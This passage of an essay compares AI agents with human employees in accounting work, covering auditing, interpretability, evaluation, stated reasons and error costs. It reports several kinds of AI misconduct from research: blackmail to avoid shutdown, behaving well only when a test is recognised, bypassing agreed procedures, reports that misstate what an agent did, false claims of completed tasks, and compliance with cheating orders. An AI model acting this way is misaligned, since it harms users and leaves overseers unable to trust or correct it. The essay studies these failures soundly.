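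Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish two programs that people tend to confuse. A "screener" gives each applicant a score. A "trainer" builds the screener from past data to predict a chosen outcome, such as a salesperson's revenue. An investigator who finds that women score lower than men can examine the outcome the designers chose, the data they supplied and how well the screener uses those data. If none of these explains the gap, its cause may lie outside the decision, for example in unequal schooling. In the hospital case, the designers had chosen the wrong outcome. But an investigator can trace faults this way only if somebody has kept the training data and other records and has to hand them over. Without rules that require this, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect than it is now.

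### What carries over to language models

Both of these works are about programs that turn a fixed set of facts into a score. Rerunning and altering cases also works for language models, and is in some ways easier, because the supervisor can change anything she can put into words. Karvonen and colleagues used this when they renamed two inputs and a model's odd mistake nearly vanished. But she has to run each version several times and note which release of the model she tested. With an agent, she also has to restore the ledger before each run, or an entry posted in the first run will affect the second. Approvals and refusals are easy to count, but someone has to judge whether two differently worded reports differ in any way that matters.

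Tracing a fault to its source is much harder. An investigator can question a screener's one stated outcome, but a language model has trained on many kinds of task, probably none of which was approving credit for this firm. Its developer holds the training data, and there is far too much of it to read. So the supervisor may prove that names affect the model's decisions and still not know why.

Repairing a language model is also less certain than repairing the hospital algorithm, whose makers could replace spending with a better measure of sickness. Fine-tuning a language model may correct the tested cases and leave others unchanged. The supervisor could more crudely remove the names from the applications before giving them to the model, but that would work for a human manager too.

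### Is AI easier to control than people?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose took the argument much further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They wrote that parents and schools can only shape people from the outside, with rewards, punishments and role models, and that children often do the opposite of what they are told. Developers can inspect and adjust every number in a model and control all its inputs. They can also try out a change in many simulated settings, resetting the model's memory each time. Pope and Belrose expected even superhuman AI to remain much more controllable than people, and put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%.

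Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepts that developers have this access and that nobody has anything like it even for a mouse's brain. But having access to a model's numbers doesn't mean understanding them. Designers can probably find out fairly quickly why a plane tends to pitch left in thin air, but it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" where one might expect "banana". Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, thought researchers would have good tools for such questions in less than ten years.

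Belrose's reply shows that she and Byrnes were partly talking about different things. She was arguing mainly about changing a model. Training can adjust its numbers towards better behaviour even if nobody understands them, but somebody still has to decide which behaviour is better. Sam Marks, another commenter, agreed with much of the essay, including its claim that developers have several advantages with AI that nobody has with people. But he worried that training rewards whatever looks good to the people judging it, so a model might learn to make errors that they don't notice.

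Byrnes also questions how long experimental results stay valid. He expects powerful AI to keep learning as it works, as people do, so even reading the morning newspaper would leave it not quite the system that researchers tested. Belrose answered that researchers can include learning in the experiment by letting the AI learn in various settings and observing the results. They can also cut its reasoning short or return it to an earlier state. Sotala pointed out that if someone had studied him for a year with such powers, their predictions wouldn't become worthless when he read a newspaper. Byrnes agreed that a newspaper probably wouldn't invalidate the predictions. He was thinking of changes over years in an AI that has to keep mastering unfamiliar problems, as a company founder does.

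Today's agents are in between. Their weights normally stay fixed while they work, but their saved notes change, so an agent that the supervisor tested in January may behave differently by June. She can copy the June notes and repeat the tests, much as Belrose suggests, which is far more than she could do with the analyst. But she has to keep retesting, and she can't test notes that the agent hasn't written yet.

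Calling a model "easy to control" also doesn't specify who can control it. Users can often find a wording, known as a jailbreak, that gets a model to do what its developer trained it not to do. Pope and Belrose count jailbreaks as a method of control, which is reasonable from the user's side. Marks replied that they show the developer has failed. A supervisor is in the developer's position. A model that is easy to steer doesn't help her if a supplier can change what it does by printing an instruction on an invoice.

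### Would employees pass the same tests?

Developers sometimes test models with elaborate tricks, such as the fictional scenarios in which Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Readers find the results alarming, but few of them know how people would behave in a comparable test. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, took up this question in an online discussion after comparing the use of AI for safety research to hiring people.

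Another participant had answered him with a story. A nonprofit hires thousands of very fast workers, all called Claude. Its recruiters trick candidates into believing they are about to lose their jobs and can keep them only by blackmailing a colleague. Many do, and the nonprofit hires them anyway. Later candidates do better, but they have heard about the trick, so their results are hard to interpret. Once hired, the workers usually do good work, but they flatter their managers, cheat on some assignments and occasionally claim to have finished things they haven't.

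Shah thought the story gave human employees too much credit. He wrote that people fail trick tests too, citing research on cognitive biases and Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many participants obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. He added that it is unclear what to conclude from Milgram. He also wrote that job candidates prepare for interviews, that employees mislead their managers and are better than models at not getting caught, and that senior staff are often yes-men. He was unsure whether people knowingly cheat on assignments as often as models do. The story's author agreed that people have these faults, but thought Claude had them to a degree that would get a human employee fired.

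Neither of them had figures for how often employees fail such tests. A company could hardly stage the blackmail scenario for its own staff, and anyone who had been through it once would be on guard the second time. Shah is right that a model's failure rate means little without a human rate to compare it with, but we may never have that human rate. He also conceded that the evidence so far shouldn't make anyone much less worried about models scheming against their developers, because current models aren't yet very capable.

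A third participant claimed that we can read Claude's mind imperfectly, but still a hundred times better than a person's. The story's author said that no one can read it, but accepted that we have somewhat better access to a model's real thoughts than to an employee's.

### Reading a model's internal state

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, so researchers also study its calculations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares two ways of finding out what these numbers mean.

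The first is to change them. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A component that seemed to represent Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the supervisor's name-swapping test carried out inside the model. If the component had represented something else, the swap should have failed. But the method takes a lot of human effort for each prompt. The components also came from a second model that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude, although they checked the effect of the swap on Claude itself.

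A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, is much cheaper and gives its results in English. Anthropic researchers make two copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a few descriptive phrases, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. The score is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

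If the two errors are 3 and 10, the score is 0.7. The scores for three Claude models were between about 0.6 and 0.8. Each autoencoder read only one layer.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists some words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and gives its purpose as breaking bad news gently. The second copy may need only the list of words. If so, someone could delete the stated purpose, or replace it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score might hardly change. They compare such a score to the correct answers of Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been responding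 to the questioner's posture.

Anthropic's own checks partly support this objection. Its researchers deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But false claims close to the subject helped more than unrelated false ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness instead of truth. The pattern was noisy, and the researchers didn't test claims about what the model was thinking. The rate of invented details also didn't fall during training.

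Even so, the descriptions have led researchers to discoveries. Some early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally responded to English-speaking users as if they were Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was representing these users as Russian, and the researchers traced the problem to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the reply. In another test, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation from it and fed the difference back into the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

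In each case the researchers had another way to check the description. Anthropic recommends such checks, and advises looking for themes that recur across descriptions instead of relying on single claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most. If a model in ordinary use were hiding an aim from its developer, there would be no independent record of that aim to check against. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to clear a model of suspicion, but less serious for someone looking for a warning, because a false lead results only in an unnecessary investigation.

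Researchers can look inside people too, though much less precisely. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2021 choice-blindness study that recorded participants' brain activity. Participants' reports of what they had chosen drew on both real internal evidence and the misleading feedback, which had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. But nobody can replace the analyst's thought of Texas with a thought of California and see what he says next. An ordinary supervisor can't do that to a commercial model either, because it requires access to the weights. She can rerun and alter cases herself, but she has to rely on the developer to examine or change anything inside the model.

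### When the worker knows it is a test

All these tests are meant to show how a worker behaves when nobody is testing it. A hospital's scoring formula can't tell a test from real work, but a language model sometimes can. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and treats the other tests as real, then

misconduct rate in tests = (1 − share of tests recognised) × misconduct rate in real work

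Suppose an agent makes unauthorised payments in 10% of real jobs, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. The tests will show a rate of only 2%, and running a million of them would only measure that wrong figure more precisely. Tests can also overstate the rate, if a model misbehaves in an obviously staged scene because it infers that misbehaviour is expected.

Small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. A forum comment by johnwittle, in *johnwittle's shortform*, describes a benchmark prompt in which a user has just learned that their dog has terminal cancer, with no product instructions and no earlier conversation. The commenter reasonably guesses that the model is very unlikely to be picturing someone with a dying dog, and is more likely working out how the researchers want it to respond.

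Anthropic's researchers have used autoencoders to look for a model's awareness of being tested. They compared tests with real conversations, edited test prompts to make them more realistic, and pushed the model's internal state towards or away from awareness. The autoencoder's measure moved as they expected, even when the model never mentioned a test. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but say it could be a reaction to artificial wording or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested. It matters more to the supervisor whether the model's behaviour changes along with that state, because if it does, the test results are misleading whatever the state is.

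People behave better when watched, too. An analyst who knows that an auditor is coming will probably check his invoices more carefully that week. Employers get around this by making surprise inspections and checking work that people did when they thought nobody was looking. The supervisor can do the same with a model by reading the logs of real jobs and building her tests from real documents. The 500 pairs of credit applications should be much harder to recognize as a test than a blackmail plot, because each conversation contains one ordinary application and nothing to show that a second copy exists.

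After a surprise inspection, the analyst may be careful for months because he expects another. The model will start its next conversation with no record of the inspection unless it has saved a note. But a later model may learn about the test if somebody publishes an account that ends up in its training data.

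## What a stated reason commits the worker to

The analyst told his supervisor that he approved the short delivery because this supplier often ships late. Suppose he made that up when she asked. A month later, another supplier with a record of late shipments delivers 90 of 100 cartons. The analyst remembers what he told her, thinks it would look odd to be stricter this time, and approves the invoice. His reason was a false account of the first decision, but it would have helped her predict the second because he acted on it after giving it.

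If people often do this, the evidence that they invent their reasons is less damaging than it looks. It is also relevant to philosophers' dispute about whether it is fair to expect better explanations from machines than from people.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in two premises and a conclusion:

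1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI systems be more transparent.

The first premise relies on evidence like the choice-blindness experiments, in which people sincerely explained choices they had not made. The second relies on the fact that we let people make decisions anyway. A manager explains a decision by saying what she believed and wanted, and nobody asks what her neurons were doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance", and Zerilli and colleagues think it should be enough for machines too.

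Experiments support their suspicion that people overrate their understanding of one another. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked people online how well they understood the way a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist makes a certain decision, or the way an algorithm makes it. Half of them had to explain the process in detail before they gave a rating. These are the average ratings, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely):

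| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the judge's task | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the recruiter's task | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the radiologist's task | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered ratings much more for human decision-makers than for algorithms, and removed most of the humans' advantage. The judge's lead over the algorithm fell from 1.39 points to 0.19.

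Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would do a job themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. In a second experiment, participants rated how well they understood the way they, a judge and an algorithm would each assess a defendant. Their ratings for themselves correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for the judge and at 0.48 with their ratings for the algorithm. In a third, some participants first described how they differed from a radiologist. Their ratings of how well they understood the radiologist's method fell by 0.36 points when they had to explain it, compared with 1.06 points for participants who hadn't described the differences.

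These ratings measure how confident people feel, and nobody checked whether those people could predict a decision. A supervisor who has worked with an analyst for three years also has better grounds for her confidence than a stranger thinking about judges. The experiments didn't involve language models, but if similarity causes the illusion, a model that writes like a colleague may well produce it too.

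### Two reasons for a higher standard

Explanations in terms of beliefs and aims are not much use when the fault is technical. Suppose the firm's software shrinks every scanned invoice before the model sees it, and the model keeps misreading sevens as ones. "I believed the total was $1,100" may be accurate, but to fix the problem someone has to look at how the system works. People also have a right to privacy that machines lack, so a supervisor can reasonably demand a full record of what the model did without demanding the same of the analyst.

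Hill himself does not dispute the first premise, but he rejects the second. He argues that we can tolerate not knowing how people reach decisions because the hidden processes are stable, similar from person to person, and safe. No human manager will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, the standard example of an AI pursuing a badly chosen goal to a disastrous end. If an AI might, its ability to explain itself as well as a person can should not reassure us, because plausible explanations could hide the danger.

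Hill makes a similar point about discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had answered that people are biased too, and that compulsory software updates could do for machines what continuing education does for professionals. Hill thinks this would work if machines were biased only in the ways people are, but he worries that they will develop new forms of prejudice and new ways to hide them.

Hill makes people sound more uniform than they are, as the insurance underwriters' widely differing prices show. Still, most human errors are of kinds managers have seen before, while a strong model can fail a question that looks no harder than three it got right. Each new version of a model may also fail differently. But Hill gives little weight to testing, which can reveal more about a model's hidden prejudices than about a credit manager's.

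### Reasons that change later decisions

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the first premise. He argues that giving a reason is partly a commitment to act on it. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and then makes decisions that conflict with that reason, can expect colleagues to call her inconsistent. People learn from childhood to avoid such criticism by acting in line with the reasons they give. An explanation can therefore become accurate about later decisions even if it was wrong about the first.

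Peters supports this with follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When researchers showed participants the same two faces again, those who had defended the face they hadn't chosen went on to pick it. In a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues, researchers asked participants to rate political statements, then misreported some of the ratings back to them. Many accepted the reversed opinion as their own and explained it. Their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

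This shows that people stick to a position they have defended, but Peters needs to show that they also apply their stated reasons to new cases. He argues partly that accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare, so people must usually follow the reasons they give. But they may also be rare because nobody checks. A credit manager's decisions sit in hundreds of separate files, and few colleagues will compare them. Peters claims only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than a machine's, most likely in fields like medicine and law where colleagues check one another's decisions. He also knew of no experiment that compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

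The same pressure can preserve a mistake. After defending his leniency once, the analyst may keep approving short deliveries because stopping would look like admitting he was wrong.

Peters was writing about systems in which one program makes the decision and a second one explains it. The second program (LIME is a widely used example) makes small changes to the input, measures how the decision changes, and lists the factors that seem to matter most. It has no influence on the first program. Suppose the first program relies on ethnicity to predict which prisoners will reoffend, but the second names age, because the two are correlated in the records. That explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A human official who cited age would at least feel some pressure to base later predictions on it.

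### Whether models keep to what they have said

A language model differs from older systems because the same model writes the reason and makes the next decision. The reason also stays in the context window, where it can influence what the model writes next. So within one conversation, a language model has the kind of feedback that Peters found missing in those older systems.

The reason may well be inaccurate when the worker gives it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that the factor a model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only about 61% of the time. But Peters's argument depends on what the worker does after giving the reason.

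Some evidence suggests that models tend to stay consistent within a conversation. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that GPT-4o shows humanlike patterns of consistency that depend on free choice. In the classic experiments on people, participants who argued for a view they didn't hold often moved towards it, especially if they felt they had chosen to argue for it. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment provides similar evidence, since Gemma tended to keep its answer when that answer was visible to it.

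However, models often break commitments even when they can see them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play simple games with payoffs. In one, several players fish the same lake, which collapses if they catch too much in total. Each model saw every player's public announcement of its planned move, including its own, and then chose privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of the time they did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

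Calling this promise-breaking is a little harsh, because the researchers had written the announcements, the games lasted one round, and there was no penalty for changing course. Human players might do much the same, but none took part. The experiment still shows that a model can go against a commitment in its context window for a better payoff.

Models can also agree to a procedure and then ignore it. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow the instructions ten times out of ten and bypassed them every time. None of the six models in the study complied under the default wording. Removing the tools that let models delegate the work was far more effective than getting their agreement, and raised compliance from zero to 75%.

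*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by programming agents to fix software, and found that reminding the agents of their plan from time to time also reduced violations and improved results. The agents had received these plans as instructions, so they were not keeping commitments of their own. They also did worse with a poor plan than with none, so a supervisor shouldn't always want an agent to stick to its plan.

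Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied plans that agents had stated themselves. They compared the plan, the log of actions and the final report in real programming sessions, most of them with Claude Code. To measure how far the work departed from the plan, they sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading, writing or running a command, and calculated

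divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps)

Suppose an agent plans to read the ledger, run a check, fetch a bank statement and write a report, but the log shows only the first and last of these steps. Two of the four planned steps appear in the right order, so the divergence is 0.5.

The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report leaned towards the plan, though reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. Peters expects people to bring their conduct into line with their words. These agents did almost the reverse, departing from their plans and then describing the work somewhat as if they hadn't. People may do this too. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in the 1980s that much of the appearance of following a plan is something people reconstruct afterwards.

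The reports also covered only about one action in eleven. Any summary has to leave most things out, but these left out just as large a share in sessions that later needed human correction. A supervisor who wants to know whether the agent did what it said should therefore check the log.

### From one conversation to the next

Unless somebody saves a stated reason, it is gone when a new conversation starts, and any consistency has to come from the model's weights. Pres, Ruis and colleagues tested this with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Self-CTRL* (2026). In one conversation, Llama described how it handled a certain kind of request. Another model then wrote requests that Llama should refuse under its stated rule, and the researchers gave Llama these requests in separate conversations. It refused only 36% of them. For example, after saying it would not produce discriminatory material, it agreed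 to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to train the model to describe its behaviour more accurately, and it then refused 92% of the requests it was supposed to refuse under its new rules. The second was to train its behaviour to fit its stated rules, which is closer to what Peters has in mind. This raised the original figure to 62%, and on a separate safety test it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 15% to 0.5%. But a comparison model rewarded for good behaviour without reference to any stated rule did slightly better than 62%, so it isn't clear that the stated rules caused the improvement. The developer also has to do the training, because a model doesn't commit its future copies to a reason by stating it.

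A model may promise to remember something even if it has no way to save a note and so can't keep the promise. When the supervisor explains split payments, for example, it might reply, "I'll remember that next time." In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminding the user to pay the rent. With no suitable tools and no information about their own setup, four small open-weight models made empty promises or falsely claimed to have done the job in 45.9% of replies. For requests to remember something, the rate was 82%.

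The program that judged the replies was sometimes too strict, but even after a generous correction the overall rate was at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol did far better, at 4.4%, mostly by saying what it couldn't do. Telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote and would remember nothing cut their rate to 25%. Even when a model can save a note, its promise means little until it has saved one, so the supervisor should check that the note exists.

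A saved note still commits a model less strongly than a person's sense of having given his word commits him. Voria and colleagues studied programming agents and found that compliance with testable written instructions averaged 59.8%.

### What holds a person to a reason

A human worker has more at stake than a wish to seem consistent. His reputation, his contract, his job and sometimes his liberty can depend on whether he does what he said. These have only partial counterparts for a model:

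| Pressure | On the analyst | Nearest counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Colleagues trust him less, and other employers may hear about it | Customers trust the model less, and its developer loses business |
| Contract | He owes the firm certain duties in return for his pay | The firm has a contract with the developer or a software vendor |
| Dismissal | He loses his income | The firm switches to another model, and the developer loses a customer |
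| Liability | He may face a lawsuit, a professional ban or prison | The firm answers for the harm, and sometimes the developer does |

In every row, a person or a company bears the harm from a model's misconduct. This gives the developer good reason to improve the model, but the model has no wages, savings or career to protect. Further training is the closest equivalent to punishment, since it can make some kinds of conduct less likely. But training works by changing the model, whereas the threat of dismissal works because the analyst can anticipate it. Threatening a model with replacement may even backfire, as Anthropic's blackmail tests suggest.

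Dismissal is also less selective with models. If one programmer in a team of a hundred keeps releasing unsafe code, the firm can fire him and lose 1% of its staff. If a hundred agents all run on the same model and one does something similar, the other ninety-nine share whatever flaw caused it, so replacing the model means replacing the whole team. The firm can instead limit what each agent may do, for example by letting one prepare payments and another release them. Firms divide duties between people for the same reason, but they don't usually have to rely on that division so heavily.

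When a model's words cause harm, the company that used it may have to pay. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. An employer usually has to answer for its employees' mistakes at work too, but an employee shares some of the consequences. If the model pays an invoice twice, the supervisor can't share the blame with it, and she will have to explain why she relied on its reasons.

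### Dishonest orders

An analyst whose supervisor asks him to falsify the accounts also has a reason to refuse, because he may lose his licence. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares how people and models respond to such orders, using the same kinds of instructions and the same tasks for both.

The first task was to report die rolls, with a payment of one cent for a reported 1 and up to six cents for a reported 6. The researchers had 390 people write instructions telling someone else how to report the rolls for them. Another 975 people, and GPT-4, then received the instructions. The people earned a bonus for doing what the instructions asked. In the second task, the worker reported someone's earnings, and 35% of whatever he declared went to the Red Cross as a tax. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's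 *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, gives these rates of compliance:

| Instruction | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | over 96% | over 96% |
| Cheat as much as possible on the die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Cheat as much as possible on the tax | 26% | 61% |

A good worker should carry out proper orders and refuse improper ones, so the two rates belong together, much as they do when a supervisor objects to an answer:

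refusal score = share of dishonest orders not carried out − share of honest orders not carried out

On the die rolls, people failed to carry out 58% of the dishonest orders and under 4% of the honest ones, so their score was between 54 and 58. GPT-4 scored between 3 and 7. On the tax task, people scored between 70 and 74 and GPT-4 between 35 and 39.

When Köbis and colleagues gave each kind of worker the instructions meant for the other, many people still refused and GPT-4 still complied, so the gap wasn't due to people writing to the machine differently. Other models mostly complied too. On the die rolls, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. The researchers' explanation is that people have a moral aversion to dishonesty, even when they are paid to cheat for someone else, and that models have no such aversion.

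All these models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, and a model might treat a request to fake a die roll as a game. That is less plausible for the tax task, where cheating took money from a charity, and the models did comply less often there.

The worker's refusal matters more because delegating makes it easier for the supervisor to be dishonest. 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. But when they delegated the reports to a simple program by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them ask for cheating without saying so. A supervisor who tells an agent to "get the overdue total down by Friday" can similarly claim she never asked it to cheat.

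A worker who objects is harder to direct. If the analyst refuses to write off a debt that really is uncollectable, the supervisor will have to spend an hour showing him the correspondence. Models that have learned to refuse can be just as tiresome. When Pres and colleagues trained Llama to follow its stated rules, it went from refusing 1% of ordinary, harmless requests to refusing 10%.

A fraud needs the cooperation of everyone who handles it, so workers who sometimes refuse make it harder to carry out. Suppose a false invoice has to get past three people, each of whom would go along with it 42% of the time, as in the die-roll task. If they decide independently, all three will go along with it about 7% of the time (0.42³). If each worker complies 93% of the time instead, the figure is about 80%. If all three are copies of one model, it may be closer to 93%, because copies that receive the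 same order tend to respond alike.

Supervisors may not choose the safer worker. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could pick a worker after seeing its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine. The researchers also added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best at the end of the user's message. A dishonest supervisor will leave out such a ban, so the firm would have to build it into the software and keep her from removing it.

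## Deciding how much work to hand over

Another forty invoices have arrived, and the supervisor has to decide who gets them and how closely to check the result. The worker who makes more errors may still cost the company less if those errors are easier to spot. An error that she spots may take a minute to fix, while one that nobody spots could mean paying a supplier twice.

### What one invoice costs

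To compare her two workers, she can put all their costs on one scale:

cost of an average error = (chance of catching it × cost of explaining and repairing it) + (chance of missing it × loss if missed)

expected cost of a task = price of the work + cost of checking + (error rate × cost of an average error)

The figures below are illustrative. The model has two columns because the results depend heavily on the kind of errors it makes. One column is for errors that are fairly common but easy to spot, such as reporting a paid invoice as unpaid. The other is for errors that are rare but hard to spot, such as misreading a digit in a way that leaves a believable total.

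| | Analyst | Model with obvious errors | Model with hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the work | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Cost of checking | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Error rate | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Chance of catching an error | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Cost of explaining and repairing it | $40 | $2 | $2 |
| Loss if missed | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Cost of an average error | $63.00 | $26.90 | $450.20 |
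| Expected cost per invoice | $5.26 | $2.58 | $6.00 |

The model whose errors are obvious makes twice as many errors as the analyst, but they cost the firm less, $1.08 per invoice compared with $1.26 for his. Most of the cost of the analyst's errors is the time he and the supervisor spend going through the correspondence and agreeing on what went wrong. When the model makes an error, she types a sentence and runs the invoice again. The model's error rate could rise to 4.7% before its errors cost as much as the analyst's.

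Fixing errors cheaply only helps when somebody catches them, so it matters less when a missed error is very expensive. If each missed error cost $5,000 instead of $500, the model's errors would cost as much as the analyst's once its error rate reached 2.3%, barely above his.

The model with hidden errors is wrong half as often as the analyst but is still the most expensive of the three. Its total cost would exceed his even if its work were free. Her usual check isn't worth doing here, because it costs $1.00 per invoice and saves only about $0.50. Without it, the cost falls to $5.50, which is still above the analyst's. A $1.00 check would have to catch about a quarter of the hidden errors to bring the cost down to his.

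She can easily record what the work costs and how long she spends checking it. The error rate and the chance of catching an error are harder to measure, because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. She could plant some faulty invoices in the folder and see how many the check catches, but this only covers the kinds of fault she thought of. She could also have two people check the same folder separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second checker found half of the errors that the first one found, so he probably catches about half of all errors. Since he found 15, there are probably about 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about 5 remain.

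### Many copies of one worker

The comparison so far treats each invoice separately and leaves out the cost of learning where a new worker goes wrong. Suppose this takes $2,000 of the supervisor's time. A firm with a hundred analysts who each stay two and a half years has forty newcomers a year, and spends $80,000 a year learning about them. If it uses one model instead and the developer releases three new versions a year, it spends $6,000, because what she learns about one copy applies to every other copy of that version. A firm with only ten analysts would spend $8,000 a year learning about them, so it would save much less by switching to the model.

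Other firms can test the same model a manager uses and publish what they find, but nobody publishes such tests of her analyst. That can save her some testing, but two copies of the model may behave differently if they have different instructions or saved notes. And since models' performance is uneven across tasks, what she learns from invoices may not apply to contracts.

The drawback of using copies is that they tend to make the same errors. If n tasks are alike and the losses on any two of them have a correlation of r, then

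variance of total loss = n × variance of the loss on one task × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0, errors on different tasks are unrelated. When r is 1, either every task goes wrong or none does.

Take a year with 1,000 invoices, where 1% contain an uncaught error that costs $500. The expected loss is $5,000, whatever the correlation. The variance of the loss on one invoice is 0.01 × 0.99 × 500² = 2,475, and the standard deviation of the year's loss is the square root of the total variance:

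| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the year's loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,600 |
| 0.01 | $5,200 |
| 0.1 | $15,800 |
| 1 | $49,700 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in practice, more than triples the standard deviation. With perfect correlation, the firm loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500,000 in the other. A large firm might not mind, since the average loss is the same, but a small one might not survive the bad year.

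Handing over more work doesn't average out correlated errors. If errors are unrelated, going from 1,000 invoices to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the loss from about 31% of the expected loss to 10%. If errors have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays at more than three times the expected loss.

People's errors aren't independent either, since analysts who learned from the same misleading manual will make the same mistake. But *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents built on one model, or on closely related ones, offer fewer independent opinions than the same number of people would. This also weakens the two-checker method. If both checkers are copies of one model, their lists will overlap heavily and she will think that hardly any errors remain. A model from another developer should be a better second checker,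 though perhaps not by much, because Kelly and colleagues found that different models often failed the same question.

One advantage of shared errors is that finding one can lead her to the rest. If the same fault affects a tenth of the invoices, a random sample of thirty will include at least one faulty invoice 96% of the time. If she recognises the fault, she can search the other 970 invoices for it and correct the model once. With ten analysts who each had a different bad habit, she would need ten such investigations. So she should have the model process a small batch first and check it carefully before handing over the rest.

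### Damage over a long job

A mistake on one invoice usually doesn't affect the others, but a mistake in a ledger that a model edits every day can carry into later edits, because each edit starts from the result of the last one. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how errors build up in such work, using documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and sheet music.

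The researchers used edits that a second instruction can undo, so they didn't need an answer key. In one task, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a new session. If it does both steps perfectly, it ends up with the original ledger. Each test consisted of ten such pairs in a row, or twenty edits. For each field, the researchers wrote a program to compare the meaning of the final document with that of the original. In a recipe, for example, the program would accept 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but not 800 g.

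The three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had damaged about 25% of the content on average after twenty edits, and the average for all nineteen models was about 50%. Seventeen of the nineteen could edit Python programs with practically no damage, but the best model reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

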